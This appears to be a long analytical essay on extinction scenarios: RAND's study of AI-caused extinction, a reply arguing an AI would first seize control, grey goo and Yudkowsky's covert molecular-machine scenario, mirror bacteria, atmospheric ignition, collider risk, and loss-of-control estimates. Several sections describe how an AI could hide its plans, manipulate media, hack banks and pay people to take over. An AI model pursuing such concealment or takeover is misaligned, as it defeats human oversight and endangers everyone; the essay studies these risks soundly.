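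The RAND study argues that nobody could cause this by accident, because an attacker would have to hide the work from human observers. That seems right for today's industry. Aluminium smelters, chip factories and other plants unintentionally release only tens of thousands of tonnes of very strong greenhouse gases a year. An industry a thousand times larger with equally poor controls would release tens of millions of tonnes a year. It could reach Vermeer's amount in about a decade without anyone intending harm, though its waste heat would be a more urgent problem by then.

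### What an AI would need

Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction by any of these methods. It would have to have human extinction as a goal. It would need control of the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help and keep its plans hidden. And it would have to keep working after the people who maintain it had died. He argues that an AI lacking any one of these would fail, but accepts that someone might create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

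The ability to work without people affects timing the most of the four. An AI that still needed humans to repair power lines and make chips would destroy itself along with them. If RAND is right, a deliberate extinction that requires follow-up attacks could not succeed until robots could run most of the economy, which ties its timing to the industrial explosion. An AI that did not mind being destroyed could start sooner, but it would still need working machines to reach the last survivors.

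The requirement is less convincing for greenhouse gases. Once enough gas was in the air, the heating would continue for centuries without any machines. According to The Sociable's summary of this scenario, the RAND study lists only three minimum capabilities: running chemical production on a large scale, hiding it, and wanting extinction. An AI might still have to keep operating to stop people from shading the planet.

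The study also says "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect". A government or a very rich group could in principle order the factories without AI's help. Vermeer therefore concludes that restricting such chemicals, reducing nuclear arsenals and watching for pandemics would lower the risk of extinction whoever the attacker was.

Newspaper accounts have made the findings sound more reassuring than they are. The Los Angeles Times column says the researchers acknowledged that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out" but thought they probably should be. The researchers did stress how much an attacker would have to overcome, but they found one scenario that might falsify their hypothesis and another they could not exclude.

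Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development. He writes that a shutdown would make sense only if people cared little about the benefits of AI, but someone can value those benefits highly and still prefer to wait until the danger is smaller. Opinion within RAND may have changed since. Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* describes a later RAND report that recommends making sure new systems are safe before companies build them or release them widely.

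### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to draw public attention to extinction risks, thinks RAND asked the wrong question. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that an AI would try to take control before it tried to kill everyone. People who seize power show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, and rarely kill all their subjects. Once an AI had firm control, it could bring about extinction by any method, however slow.

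Its main example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The Netherlands surrendered after the bombing killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. The Observatory adds that an AI might meet even less resistance if it manipulated the news and social media, or hacked banks and paid people to work for it.

The bombing of Rotterdam is weaker evidence than it appears. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had overrun much of the country in five days and threatened to bomb Utrecht next. An AI would need comparable force. The Dutch also expected to survive the occupation, whereas people who knew that their conqueror wanted them extinct would have little reason to give in. An AI could conceal that aim, but then its victory would depend on the deception lasting. The occupation ended after five years because the Germans had enemies abroad, but the Observatory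 imagines control of the whole world.

Even so, the reply's logic is sound. If an AI had secure and permanent control, the difficulty of killing everyone quickly would hardly matter. Control would also remove most of the obstacles in RAND's gas scenario. The AI would not have to hide its factories from inspectors, and nobody could shade the planet to undo the damage. It would still need machines to replace its human workers, but it could keep people alive until it had those machines.

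The reply therefore shifts the uncertainty about extinction to an earlier step, whether an AI could take control and keep it. The Observatory offers historical analogies for this step but no estimate of what taking and keeping control would require. It concedes that its argument is speculative and that calculation could do little to settle it. RAND's question is narrower, but people can make progress on it with physics and biology.

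Some readers of the reply made a similar point in the comments. One thought the Observatory should have given a concrete strategy that RAND had missed, and accused it of moving the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that could cause extinction. A defender of the reply answered that control makes killing easier, because whoever rules a population can force one part of it to kill another, as has happened in many genocides. That is true, but the people who carried out those genocides expected to survive them. Another commenter suggested asking sceptics how many people an AI could kill at most. That question would include the outcomes RAND set aside, such as a war that killed five billion people.

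Researchers usually count some of those outcomes as existential risks. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) explains that the term covers both the death of everyone and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. In the 2024 RAND discussion, Vermeer's colleague Benjamin Boudreaux described a slower danger, in which AI gradually weakens institutions and people's ability to direct their own lives. He thinks this could happen without superintelligence if effects that have already begun get worse. Losing control in that way would not count as extinction under RAND's test as long as a few thousand people were alive.

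Testing each method separately can also understate the danger. Kemp (2023) argues similarly that climate change is so hard to separate from other environmental damage that it is not sensible to ask whether it is an existential threat. The RAND study partly agrees. It says a capable attacker might combine methods, so that a less deadly pathogen could be enough if nuclear weapons struck the places where survivors had gathered. It adds that a small remaining population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

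The Observatory also objects that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three kinds of attack that people chose because they already knew about them. Vermeer mentions that those most certain of extinction expect a superintelligence to use new technology, such as nanotechnology. His team did not test that possibility, so their findings are strongest for an AI limited to weapons and chemicals that people already know how to make.

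## Self-replicating machines and organisms that consume the biosphere

RAND's team did not test nanotechnology. Writers who fear it imagine a microscopic machine that builds copies of itself out of living things. The copies would do the same until no living things were left. The idea is older than the debate about AI. In a 1972 lecture, the physicist Freeman Dyson said he assumed people would learn to build self-reproducing machines during the next century, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004).

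The American engineer Eric Drexler made the danger famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He proposed "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would build products, including more assemblers, atom by atom. He imagined artificial plants with inedible leaves that crowd out real plants, and tough artificial bacteria that eat anything, spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This became known as the grey goo problem. Drexler was thinking mainly of accidents, and noted that people already had trouble controlling viruses and fruit flies.

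Bacteria are self-replicating machines, and in more than three billion years none has consumed the biosphere. Each kind can digest only some substances and tolerate only some conditions, and other organisms eat it. Grey goo would therefore have to be much better than bacteria at surviving in natural environments, and the scenario depends on whether such a machine is possible.

### Yudkowsky's molecular machines

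In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky uses the same technology to explain how a superintelligence could kill everyone without already controlling any factories. The AI orders proteins from commercial laboratories and persuades or pays someone to mix them, without revealing that it is an AI. The proteins form a simple factory, which builds the real machines. Yudkowsky calls this a "lower bound", meaning a superintelligence could do at least this well and might find something better.

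The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's edition of *AGI Ruin* describes "diamondoid bacteria" that run on sunlight and build copies of themselves from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. In this scenario, they spread on high-altitude winds, hide in people's blood and strike at a set time, killing everyone within the same second.

In this scenario, the machines do what their designer intended, whereas Drexler's escape by accident. They also need to kill only people, who make up less than a hundredth of one percent of the mass of living things. Both differences matter in judging the best-known grey goo calculation, which concerns the whole biosphere.

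### Freitas's calculation

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) worked out how fast machines could convert all living matter into copies of themselves. Robert Freitas was then a researcher at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company in Texas, and Yudkowsky commented on his drafts. The programmer Hal Finney had several concerns about the result, but in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000) he thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often been about generalities.

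Freitas thinks self-replicating machines would eat living things because organisms contain both carbon to build with and energy to run on. Ordinary rock has about a thousandth the concentration of carbon and almost no usable energy. He estimates that the smallest such machine would contain about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in perhaps 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria.

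Suppose that a microgram of such machines escapes. Freitas puts the total mass of living things at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, which is 5 × 10²⁴ times as much. The number of doublings needed to match it is

log₂(5 × 10²⁴) ≈ 82

82 doublings take less than two and a half hours at 100 seconds each, a little over a day at 20 minutes each, and less than three months at one day each. The starting amount hardly matters, since starting with a gram would reduce the number of doublings by only 20. A 2018 census of life on Earth found about half as much carbon as Freitas assumed, which would reduce the number by one more.

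After 72 doublings, the machines would have consumed only about a thousandth of the biosphere, and the next ten doublings would consume the rest. At 100 seconds per doubling, defenders who first noticed the damage after the 72nd doubling would have about 17 minutes left.

No replicator could sustain that pace across the planet. Machines released in one place and carried by typical winds would take about a month to spread around the world, although an attacker could avoid this delay by releasing them in many places. The machines might also run short of materials. Published designs need much more sulphur than living things contain, which could slow copying by a factor of up to 41. Freitas thinks better designs could reduce some of these shortages.

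### Why heat limits the speed

Breaking molecules apart and rebuilding them as something like diamond releases waste heat. Freitas assumes 100 million joules for every kilogram converted, based on Drexler's estimate for methods that do not try hard to save energy. Converting all living matter would then release 5 × 10²³ joules. To keep the planet within 4 °C of its starting temperature, the machines could give off at most about 10¹⁶ watts in his simple model, roughly 500 times the power humanity uses now. At that limit, the conversion would take about 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 20 months, the figure in his abstract.

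Faster machines would make the planet hotter. The table shows Freitas's estimates of how long the final doubling would take at different temperatures. The lowest is 8 °C, the average in his model, which leaves out the greenhouse effect. The last column assumes machines a thousand times more efficient. Drexler considered such machines possible in theory, but nobody knows how to design them.

| Average surface temperature | Warming | Final doubling at 100 million joules per kg | At 0.1 million joules per kg |
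|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 4 °C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 19 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 47 °C | 39 °C | 6–7 weeks | 1 hour |
| 100 °C | 92 °C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

At about 100 °C, water boils and the machines lose the liquid that much of their chemistry might require. At higher temperatures, the biomass they consume burns. An attacker who wanted to avoid notice would have to work slowly. Freitas argues that satellites could detect a process that warmed the planet by 4 °C, leaving more than a year to respond, while a much faster one would be even easier to detect. A process slow enough to escape heat sensors would take many years, and plants might regrow some of what it consumed. To outpace this regrowth, it would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter each year.

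The 20-month figure is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Freitas treats 20 months as the length of the final doubling alone and says the whole heat-limited phase lasts about twice as long, which would be more than three years. He also expects at most 23% of the living matter to end up as machines, because carbon makes up that share of it. If the figure of 100 million joules per kilogram applies only to the finished machines, the process would take between four and five months.

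The machines might run out of energy before they consumed the whole biosphere. Burning every living thing would release about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the energy assumed in Freitas's 20-month estimate, so the machines would also have to collect sunlight to convert everything. Freitas acknowledges that chemical energy alone may not be enough, but adds that carbon left over as carbon dioxide would still be lost to the biosphere.

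### Attacks below the heat limit

These limits protect the biosphere much better than they protect people. Freitas calculates that machines drilling through a human body would need a combined mass of about 42 grams to kill within one second. For eight billion people, that comes to about 340,000 tonnes. Making that mass of machines would release roughly as much heat as humanity's energy use does in half an hour, too little for any satellite to detect as global warming.

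Freitas also considers machines that live on air and sunlight, as Yudkowsky's do. He finds that they could block out the Sun two days after a single one was released. Instruments that measure sunlight would detect a 1% dimming only three and a half hours before the sky went dark, though sensitive dust monitors might detect the machines much earlier. The 340,000 tonnes would be about a tenth of the amount needed for that 1% dimming.

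But machines floating in the air would not reach people in such quantities by chance. If the machines dimmed sunlight by 1%, Freitas estimates that each person's lungs would contain about 10,000 of them, weighing about two billionths of a gram in total. To kill everyone at once, the machines would have to seek people out, multiply inside them or do their damage with far less material, which would make them harder to design than machines that only copy themselves.

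Freitas believes defenders could cope if they prepared. He recommends constant infrared monitoring from space, research on countermeasures and a moratorium on building artificial replicators that can forage for themselves. Against the airborne machines, he designs a fleet of tiny robots that could sweep the whole atmosphere with fine nets in about 24 hours. Freitas and Merkle add that a ban on nanotechnology research would make the world more dangerous, because it would not stop everyone and would mainly slow the responsible groups developing defences. The computer scientist Bill Joy objected that a defensive shield of this kind would be too dangerous to deploy.

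All this assumes defenders have machines about as good as the attacker's. A superintelligence that had just invented the technology might be the only one to have it. The infrared satellites would still work in that case, but the nets would not exist.

### Smalley, Drexler and the retreat from grey goo

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that Drexler's assemblers could not work. He said that a machine controlling a chemical reaction would have to guide many atoms at once, and that its "fingers", themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. They would also be sticky, because an atom bonded to a finger might not come off. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He pointed to enzymes and to ribosomes, which make proteins in cells, as evidence that molecules can be brought together precisely enough to build things. Smalley answered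 that enzymes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon chips.

Both men had a point. Cells are molecular machines that copy themselves, so self-replication breaks no law of physics. But their existence only shows that it is possible for soft, wet machines with the weaknesses of cells, and grey goo is supposed to be tougher than life.

In 2004 Drexler largely dropped the accident scenario. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) announced "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), the paper concludes that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need machines that copy themselves. Like a car plant, a molecular factory can make products without being able to move around and consume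 vegetation.

Drexler, in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, calls the scenario "an obsolete distraction" but says advanced nanotechnologies still raise serious concerns. Press reports at the time said he was more afraid of powerful weapons that do not replicate. In his revised view, an accident is less likely because nobody would have a commercial reason to build a free-living replicator. Freitas had judged in 2000 that such a replicator was highly unlikely to arise by accident. Neither argument applies to a designer who wants a replicator, which is the case Yudkowsky describes.

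### What happened when people tried

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist titotal reviewed the attempt to build such machines. He found no use of the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" before Yudkowsky's, but researchers had worked on diamondoid mechanosynthesis, which uses mechanical force to assemble diamond-like structures a few atoms at a time. In the early 2000s, Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started a collaboration to develop it and planned to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

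One of their papers simulates a tool that places two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The atoms have to bond to the tool and then detach from it. In the simulation, a germanium version failed four times out of five because it pulled the atoms back off the surface, and a silicon version always failed. Two tools that touched could also fuse. These problems are very close to Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem. A later paper reported that the germanium tool worked every time in a better simulation, which titotal finds hard to believe.

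Only one laboratory tried experiments. Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham told titotal that his team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images of its surface. The microscope's tip regularly needs repair, and with diamond, researchers must move it to a metal sample each time. The team switched to silicon and used the tip to mechanically operate a switch on its surface. The team never placed carbon atoms on diamond, and the collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s.

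At the current pace of research, titotal guesses that nanofactories are at least 60 years away, if they are possible at all. Moriarty pointed out that 33 years after scientists first moved single atoms with a microscope, nobody had used one to build even a simple three-dimensional structure. Yudkowsky's 1999 guess that the technology would arrive by 2010 was too optimistic.

### Whether superintelligence would make the difference

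Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied in the comments that the pace of human research is the wrong guide, and asked whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem within a few years. His wild guess was about a 50% chance that some kind of very powerful nanofactory will appear, but only about 5% that it will be made of diamondoid. In contrast, titotal put the chance that a self-replicating diamondoid factory is possible at between 0 and 10%, but was more than 95% confident that some self-replicating thing more impressive than bacteria is possible.

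Kokotajlo and titotal disagree mainly about experiments. Accurate simulations of this chemistry can take days or weeks on a supercomputer and are still approximate, so titotal expects an AI to need laboratory work. If it relied on people, it would have to wait for them to order parts and prepare samples. He thinks people would need several years to build a fully automated laboratory. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligences with a country's cooperation could build one in a year or two and then direct far more research than humanity has ever done.

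Kokotajlo is right that a failed human project is weak evidence of what a million superintelligences could do. But his scenario lacks much of what made Yudkowsky's frightening. His AI already controls an obedient country, rather than working unnoticed by email as Yudkowsky's does. Kokotajlo accepts that secrecy would make the work much harder.

Yudkowsky endorsed Kokotajlo's reply, and said he now mostly speaks of "covalently bonded" bacteria because the word "diamondoid" makes people object that nobody knows how to build diamond this way. The new term does not distinguish his machines from living bacteria, which are also full of covalent bonds. He claims that machines with a dense network of such bonds could tear through cells held together by weaker forces. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that strength has several meanings. A large diamond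 crystal withstands impact less well than some materials made of proteins, and poorly joined diamond grains could crumble like sand.

Another commenter under titotal's post argued that giving up diamond would mean losing the stiffness that was supposed to let the machines place each atom reliably. With softer parts, molecules drift into place by chance and some steps fail, so the machine would need a whole system for repair and recycling and would end up looking much more like a cell.

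### Are cells already near the limit?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computing on LessWrong, argued in 2023 that a superintelligence could not improve much on cells as replicators. Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy needed to put information into a fixed form, which a cell does every time it copies its DNA. By his account, cells already copy themselves using close to that minimum. If so, an artificial replicator might differ from a bacterium but could not do the same job with a tiny fraction of the energy.

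*grey goo is unlikely* adds limits unrelated to information. Very small machines can't keep one part much hotter than another, which rules out methods such as melting material to shape it. Replicators made of rare materials would also have trouble finding more of them outdoors. Algae in much of the ocean already grow slowly for lack of iron, and a metal-based competitor would face the same shortage.

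Cannell's argument is stronger against claims of extreme speed and efficiency, such as those in the last column of Freitas's table, than against the claim that a designed replicator could be deadly. An invasive species can ruin an island without using energy more efficiently than the native species do, if they have no defence against it. Evolution has also tried only a limited range of materials, because each step had to start from an organism that already worked.

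Progress since 2023 has come mostly from biology. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2025 researchers used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked. Some work on mechanical assembly also continues. A commenter on a copy of titotal's post wrote that two or three private companies were pursuing it. In 2025 one team reported that it could repeatedly pull hydrogen atoms off a microscope tip with molecules fixed to a silicon surface, which is still far from making a machine that builds another machine.

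Several commenters on the same post thought the choice of material hardly mattered, since engineered bacteria could kill everyone without any diamond. Another replied that supporters who replace a failed mechanism with a different one should become at least somewhat less confident in the conclusion. That is good advice, but the most worrying biological scenario came from people who were not defending Yudkowsky.

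### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. They included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Greg Winter, and some had worked towards making such cells. A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied the article.

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. No such organism exists, and the scientists thought making one was probably at least a decade away.

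The scientists worry about mirror bacteria because living things often recognise one another by the shape of their molecules. Immune systems identify many microbes by molecules that fit their sensors, and enzymes break down proteins that fit them, but mirror versions might not fit. The scientists concluded that mirror bacteria could probably escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, so an infection that a healthy body would normally stop might become fatal. Most viruses that attack bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microscopic predators might be unable to digest them.

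If a mirror bacterium could live in soil and water, people and animals might keep catching it from their surroundings, even if it did not spread from person to person. The article could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Drugs might save some patients, but nobody could treat all the world's forests and crops.

Mirror bacteria would harm the biosphere through disease and the loss of species that others depend on. They would leave most living matter uneaten, whereas grey goo would turn the biosphere into copies of itself. The damage could take years or decades, but it might be irreversible. Freitas's heat limit would offer no protection, since bacteria already make up much of the world's living matter without overheating the planet.

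One reason for doubt is that many of the nutrients bacteria eat also have a handedness, and mirror bacteria might be unable to use them. They would have to make their own food or live on nutrients that are identical to their mirror images. The scientists thought enough of these nutrients existed for some mirror bacteria to grow in the wild, but nobody knows how well they would compete with natural bacteria, which can use many more nutrients. Researchers also don't know how a complete immune system would respond to a complete mirror cell. They have tested individual mirror molecules, but testing a whole mirror organism directly would require making one.

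Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms are a distant prospect and that restrictions could hold back useful research. Unlike mirror organisms, mirror molecules can't multiply, and they could make long-lasting medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. The 38 scientists also wanted research on mirror molecules for medicine to continue. It is harder to decide how close to a living mirror cell research should go, because some components would be useful by themselves but would also make such a cell easier to build.

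The case for caution holds even if all of this is uncertain. A mirror bacterium has few known uses that mirror molecules could not serve, so little would be lost by not creating one, while a mistake could be permanent. The scientists asked that nobody create one, even with built-in safeguards, unless strong evidence showed that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also asked funders not to support work aimed at creating one.

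This scenario needs far fewer assumptions than grey goo, because bacteria already exist and a mirror-image molecule obeys the same chemistry as the original. It also does not need a superintelligence, since the scientists expected human researchers to be able to make a mirror cell eventually. Better AI could make that possible sooner, and could also help a person or an AI system trying to cause harm. A ban that relies on persuading scientists and funders would do less to stop such a person or system.

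In 2025, scientists discussed possible limits at meetings in California, Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, though such recommendations are not binding. In January 2026, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* listed mirror life among the dangers it considered in setting its Doomsday Clock, and noted that the international community still had no plan for dealing with it.

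## Igniting the atmosphere and accidents in high-energy physics

Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, American physicists calculated whether the explosion could set the air on fire. This is the best-known case of people checking whether an act might destroy the atmosphere before doing it. Physicists later made similar checks on particle colliders, and some AI researchers now want a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

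### Teller's question

In 1942, a small group of theorists in Berkeley thought a fission bomb might produce enough heat to ignite a tank of deuterium. One of them, the physicist Edward Teller, asked what the same heat would do to air, which is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy, which might heat the neighbouring air until its nuclei fused too, and so on around the planet.

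*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) prints an interview with Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division, about the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe did the calculations and found the reaction incredibly unlikely. Enrico Fermi never believed in the danger, but he jokingly offered bets on it just before the test.

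The episode is best known for a probability estimate that may never have been made. *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (Nautilus, 2023) traces it to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been above three in a million. Later accounts turned this threshold into an estimate and changed the number. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (The Guardian, 2025) gives one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives three in 100,000, 90 times as high, though it calls the story apocryphal.

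Bethe said Buck had misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "simply impossible", not a matter of probability. He had been a little more guarded soon after the war, when he told a Senate committee, according to Time, that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely".

### Why the fire would go out

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in report LA-602, dated August 1946. That was a year after the test, but Bethe insisted that earlier calculations had already settled the question. The report remained classified until 1973.

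A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Fusion produces fast particles, which collide with nearby nuclei and keep them hot. The hot nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which give off radiation when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately chose assumptions that overstated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that nuclei react whenever they touch, and ignored the electrical repulsion that keeps them apart. Even then, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, was lowest, at about 1.6, at a little over 100 billion degrees, more than 7,000 times the temperature at the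 centre of the Sun.

No bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The particles from fusion travel a long way before they give up their energy, so a small hot region would lose most of that energy to the cold air around it. The report therefore considers a ball of air 57 metres in radius. Heating it to that temperature would take the energy from splitting about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, whereas the Nagasaki bomb split about one kilogram.

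A larger fire would also cool itself, because light leaving the hot region would strike fast electrons and carry off some of their energy, an effect Compton had helped to explain. The physicists expected this to stop the reaction within a few hundred metres. An AI system with much bigger bombs would face the same obstacle, because the energy losses depend on the air rather than on the bomb's designer.

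### The doubts in the report

The report's conclusion is weaker than Bethe's "impossible". Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought it unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to spread, but they called for better measurements and further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. They had analysed a simple advancing front of fire and left open a distant possibility that the air could burn in a more complicated way. They added that even a fire that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through radioactive contamination and the shock to the ground.

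A careful calculation can also contain a mistake. The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* describes an American bomb test on 1 March 1954 that released about 14 megatons instead of the expected four to six, because the designers had wrongly assumed that the more common form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing.

That error is a warning about expert confidence, but the two calculations had different purposes. The bomb's designers wanted the most accurate figure possible, while LA-602 was meant to give an upper limit. To change LA-602's conclusion, a mistake would have had to outweigh all its deliberate exaggeration. The evidence is also much better now than in 1945, since countries have exploded about 500 nuclear devices in the atmosphere, one with a yield of 50 megatons.

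### Colliders and cosmic rays

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, New York, in 2000, four physicists reviewed how it might destroy the Earth. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) describes the three dangers the review covered.

A particle collision might create a black hole that swallowed the planet. It might also create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary nuclei lack. If stable, the strangelet might convert all the matter it touched into more of itself. Finally, a collision might trigger vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its state of lowest energy, and a violent enough collision might start a bubble of the lower state. The bubble would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

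The main reason to think colliders are safe is that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting planets and stars for billions of years. A cosmic-ray proton striking a stationary proton needs an energy of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match a collision in the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, and detectors have recorded cosmic rays with more than a thousand times that energy. According to Tegmark and Bostrom, the Brookhaven review suggested that if such disasters are possible at all, they occur naturally at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would cause them.

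Cosmic-ray collisions differ from a collider's in the speed of their products. Two beams that meet head-on can leave a slow product, which the Earth's gravity might hold, whereas anything a cosmic ray creates keeps moving and might pass straight through the planet. A 2008 safety review of the Geneva collider addressed this difference using evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop many fast products. Astronomers still observe old stars of both kinds.

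### The selection effect and the 2005 bound

The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the simplest version of this argument. The Earth's survival does not prove that such disasters are rare, because nobody can observe that their own planet was destroyed long ago. Even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would be in one of the few regions that had escaped, so they would see a long, safe past even though they could still be in great danger.

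To avoid this selection effect, Tegmark and Bostrom looked for objects whose destruction would have left humans alive to notice it. The other planets still pull on one another as normal planets should, and many stars more than ten billion years old still shine. This is good evidence against frequent black-hole or strangelet disasters. It provides little evidence about vacuum decay, because we would not see a bubble expanding at the speed of light until it reached us.

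For vacuum decay, they used the date when the Earth formed. Suppose that a region of space is destroyed at random after an average of τ years. Its chance of surviving for a time t is then e^(−t/τ). If f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets form at time t after the Big Bang, the formation dates that observers find should follow

f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

If τ is one billion years, a region has a 5% chance of lasting another three billion. A planet that forms three billion years later than another is a twentieth as likely to end up with observers, so most observers should find that their planet formed early. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is too late to fit a high rate of destruction. Using an estimate of f(t) from other astronomers, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years.

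This gives a limit of about one natural catastrophe per billion years. If colliders are at least 1,000 times less likely than nature to cause one, the annual risk from colliders is at most one in a trillion, or 10⁻¹². This is an upper limit, so the real risk could be zero.

In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent objected to the first version of the paper, pointing out that most of these disasters could destroy a planet only after it had formed. A planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years would then be the same whenever it formed, so the Earth's late formation would not show how likely these disasters are. The revised paper includes thanks to Kent for spotting loopholes and uses the formation date only for vacuum decay, which would destroy a region whether or not it contained planets.

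Another of Kent's objections still stands. Under the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review, nature is only ten times as likely as a collider to cause a disaster, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. Kent also disputes Tegmark and Bostrom's description of 10⁻¹² as "reassuringly small". Among eight billion people, that risk amounts to less than one expected death per century, but he argues that the loss of all future generations should also count. He adds that accepting such a risk would be far out of line with radiation policy.

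### Devices that nature never builds

Tegmark and Bostrom say their limit does not apply to disasters that become possible only with new technology, such as engineered microbes or nanotechnology. The cosmic-ray argument works because two protons colliding at a given energy behave the same way whether a collider or an exploding star accelerated them. No known natural process assembles a mirror bacterium or a self-copying machine made of diamond, so the survival of planets for billions of years is no evidence about either.

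Nautilus describes Kurt Vonnegut's 1963 novel *Cat's Cradle*, in which a scientist invents a form of ice that stays solid at room temperature. A piece falls into the sea and all the oceans freeze. Something faintly similar happened in 1998 to ritonavir, an HIV drug. A previously unknown, more stable crystal form appeared, and tiny seeds of it caused new batches to crystallise in the same way. The new form dissolved poorly, so the manufacturer had to withdraw the capsules. The damage went no further because the seeds could convert only ritonavir.

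In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most technologies so far have been useful or only moderately harmful, but the urn might contain a black ball, a technology that devastates civilisation by default. One kind of black ball he describes has a hidden physical danger that its inventors discover only when they use it.

An intelligence explosion would speed up research, including any that could cause a catastrophic accident. Suppose a century of research at today's pace carries a 1% chance of such an accident. If AI systems did the same research in five years, the total risk would still be 1%, but the average annual risk would be 20 times as high. Scientists and governments would also have much less time to examine each discovery. In 1942 one organisation controlled the work, and leaders such as Compton could stop the test,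 but thousands of automated laboratories might have nobody in a position to stop a dangerous experiment.

Better AI could also make accidents less likely, since it could check the physics of an experiment more thoroughly than people can. Known physics predicts what happens at everyday temperatures and energies very well, which leaves little room for a surprise that destroys a planet. Biology and chemistry leave more room, because we may know the laws without knowing how a complicated new system will behave. The 1% figure is only an illustration, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real one.

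### The Compton constant

Engels, Tegmark and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology want AI researchers to estimate the "Compton constant", their term for the probability that a superintelligence escapes human control. The Guardian reports that Tegmark puts it at 90% and thinks companies building such systems should have to calculate it, rather than just say "we feel good about it". He hopes that a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for international safety rules. By July 2026 no AI company had published an estimate, according to a personal newsletter, gcoleman86's *The Comet is Visible and Almost Nobody is Looking Up* (2026).

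The constant describes one attempt to control a new system. If people repeat the attempt every τ years, with an independent probability p of permanently losing control each time, the chance that they are still in control after t years is

(1 − p)^(t/τ)

If each new system carries a 1% risk of loss of control and one is built each year, the chance of having kept control falls to half after 69 years. If an intelligence explosion produced a new system every month, the chance would fall to half in less than six years. With a monthly system and a 10% risk each time, it would fall to half in less than seven months.

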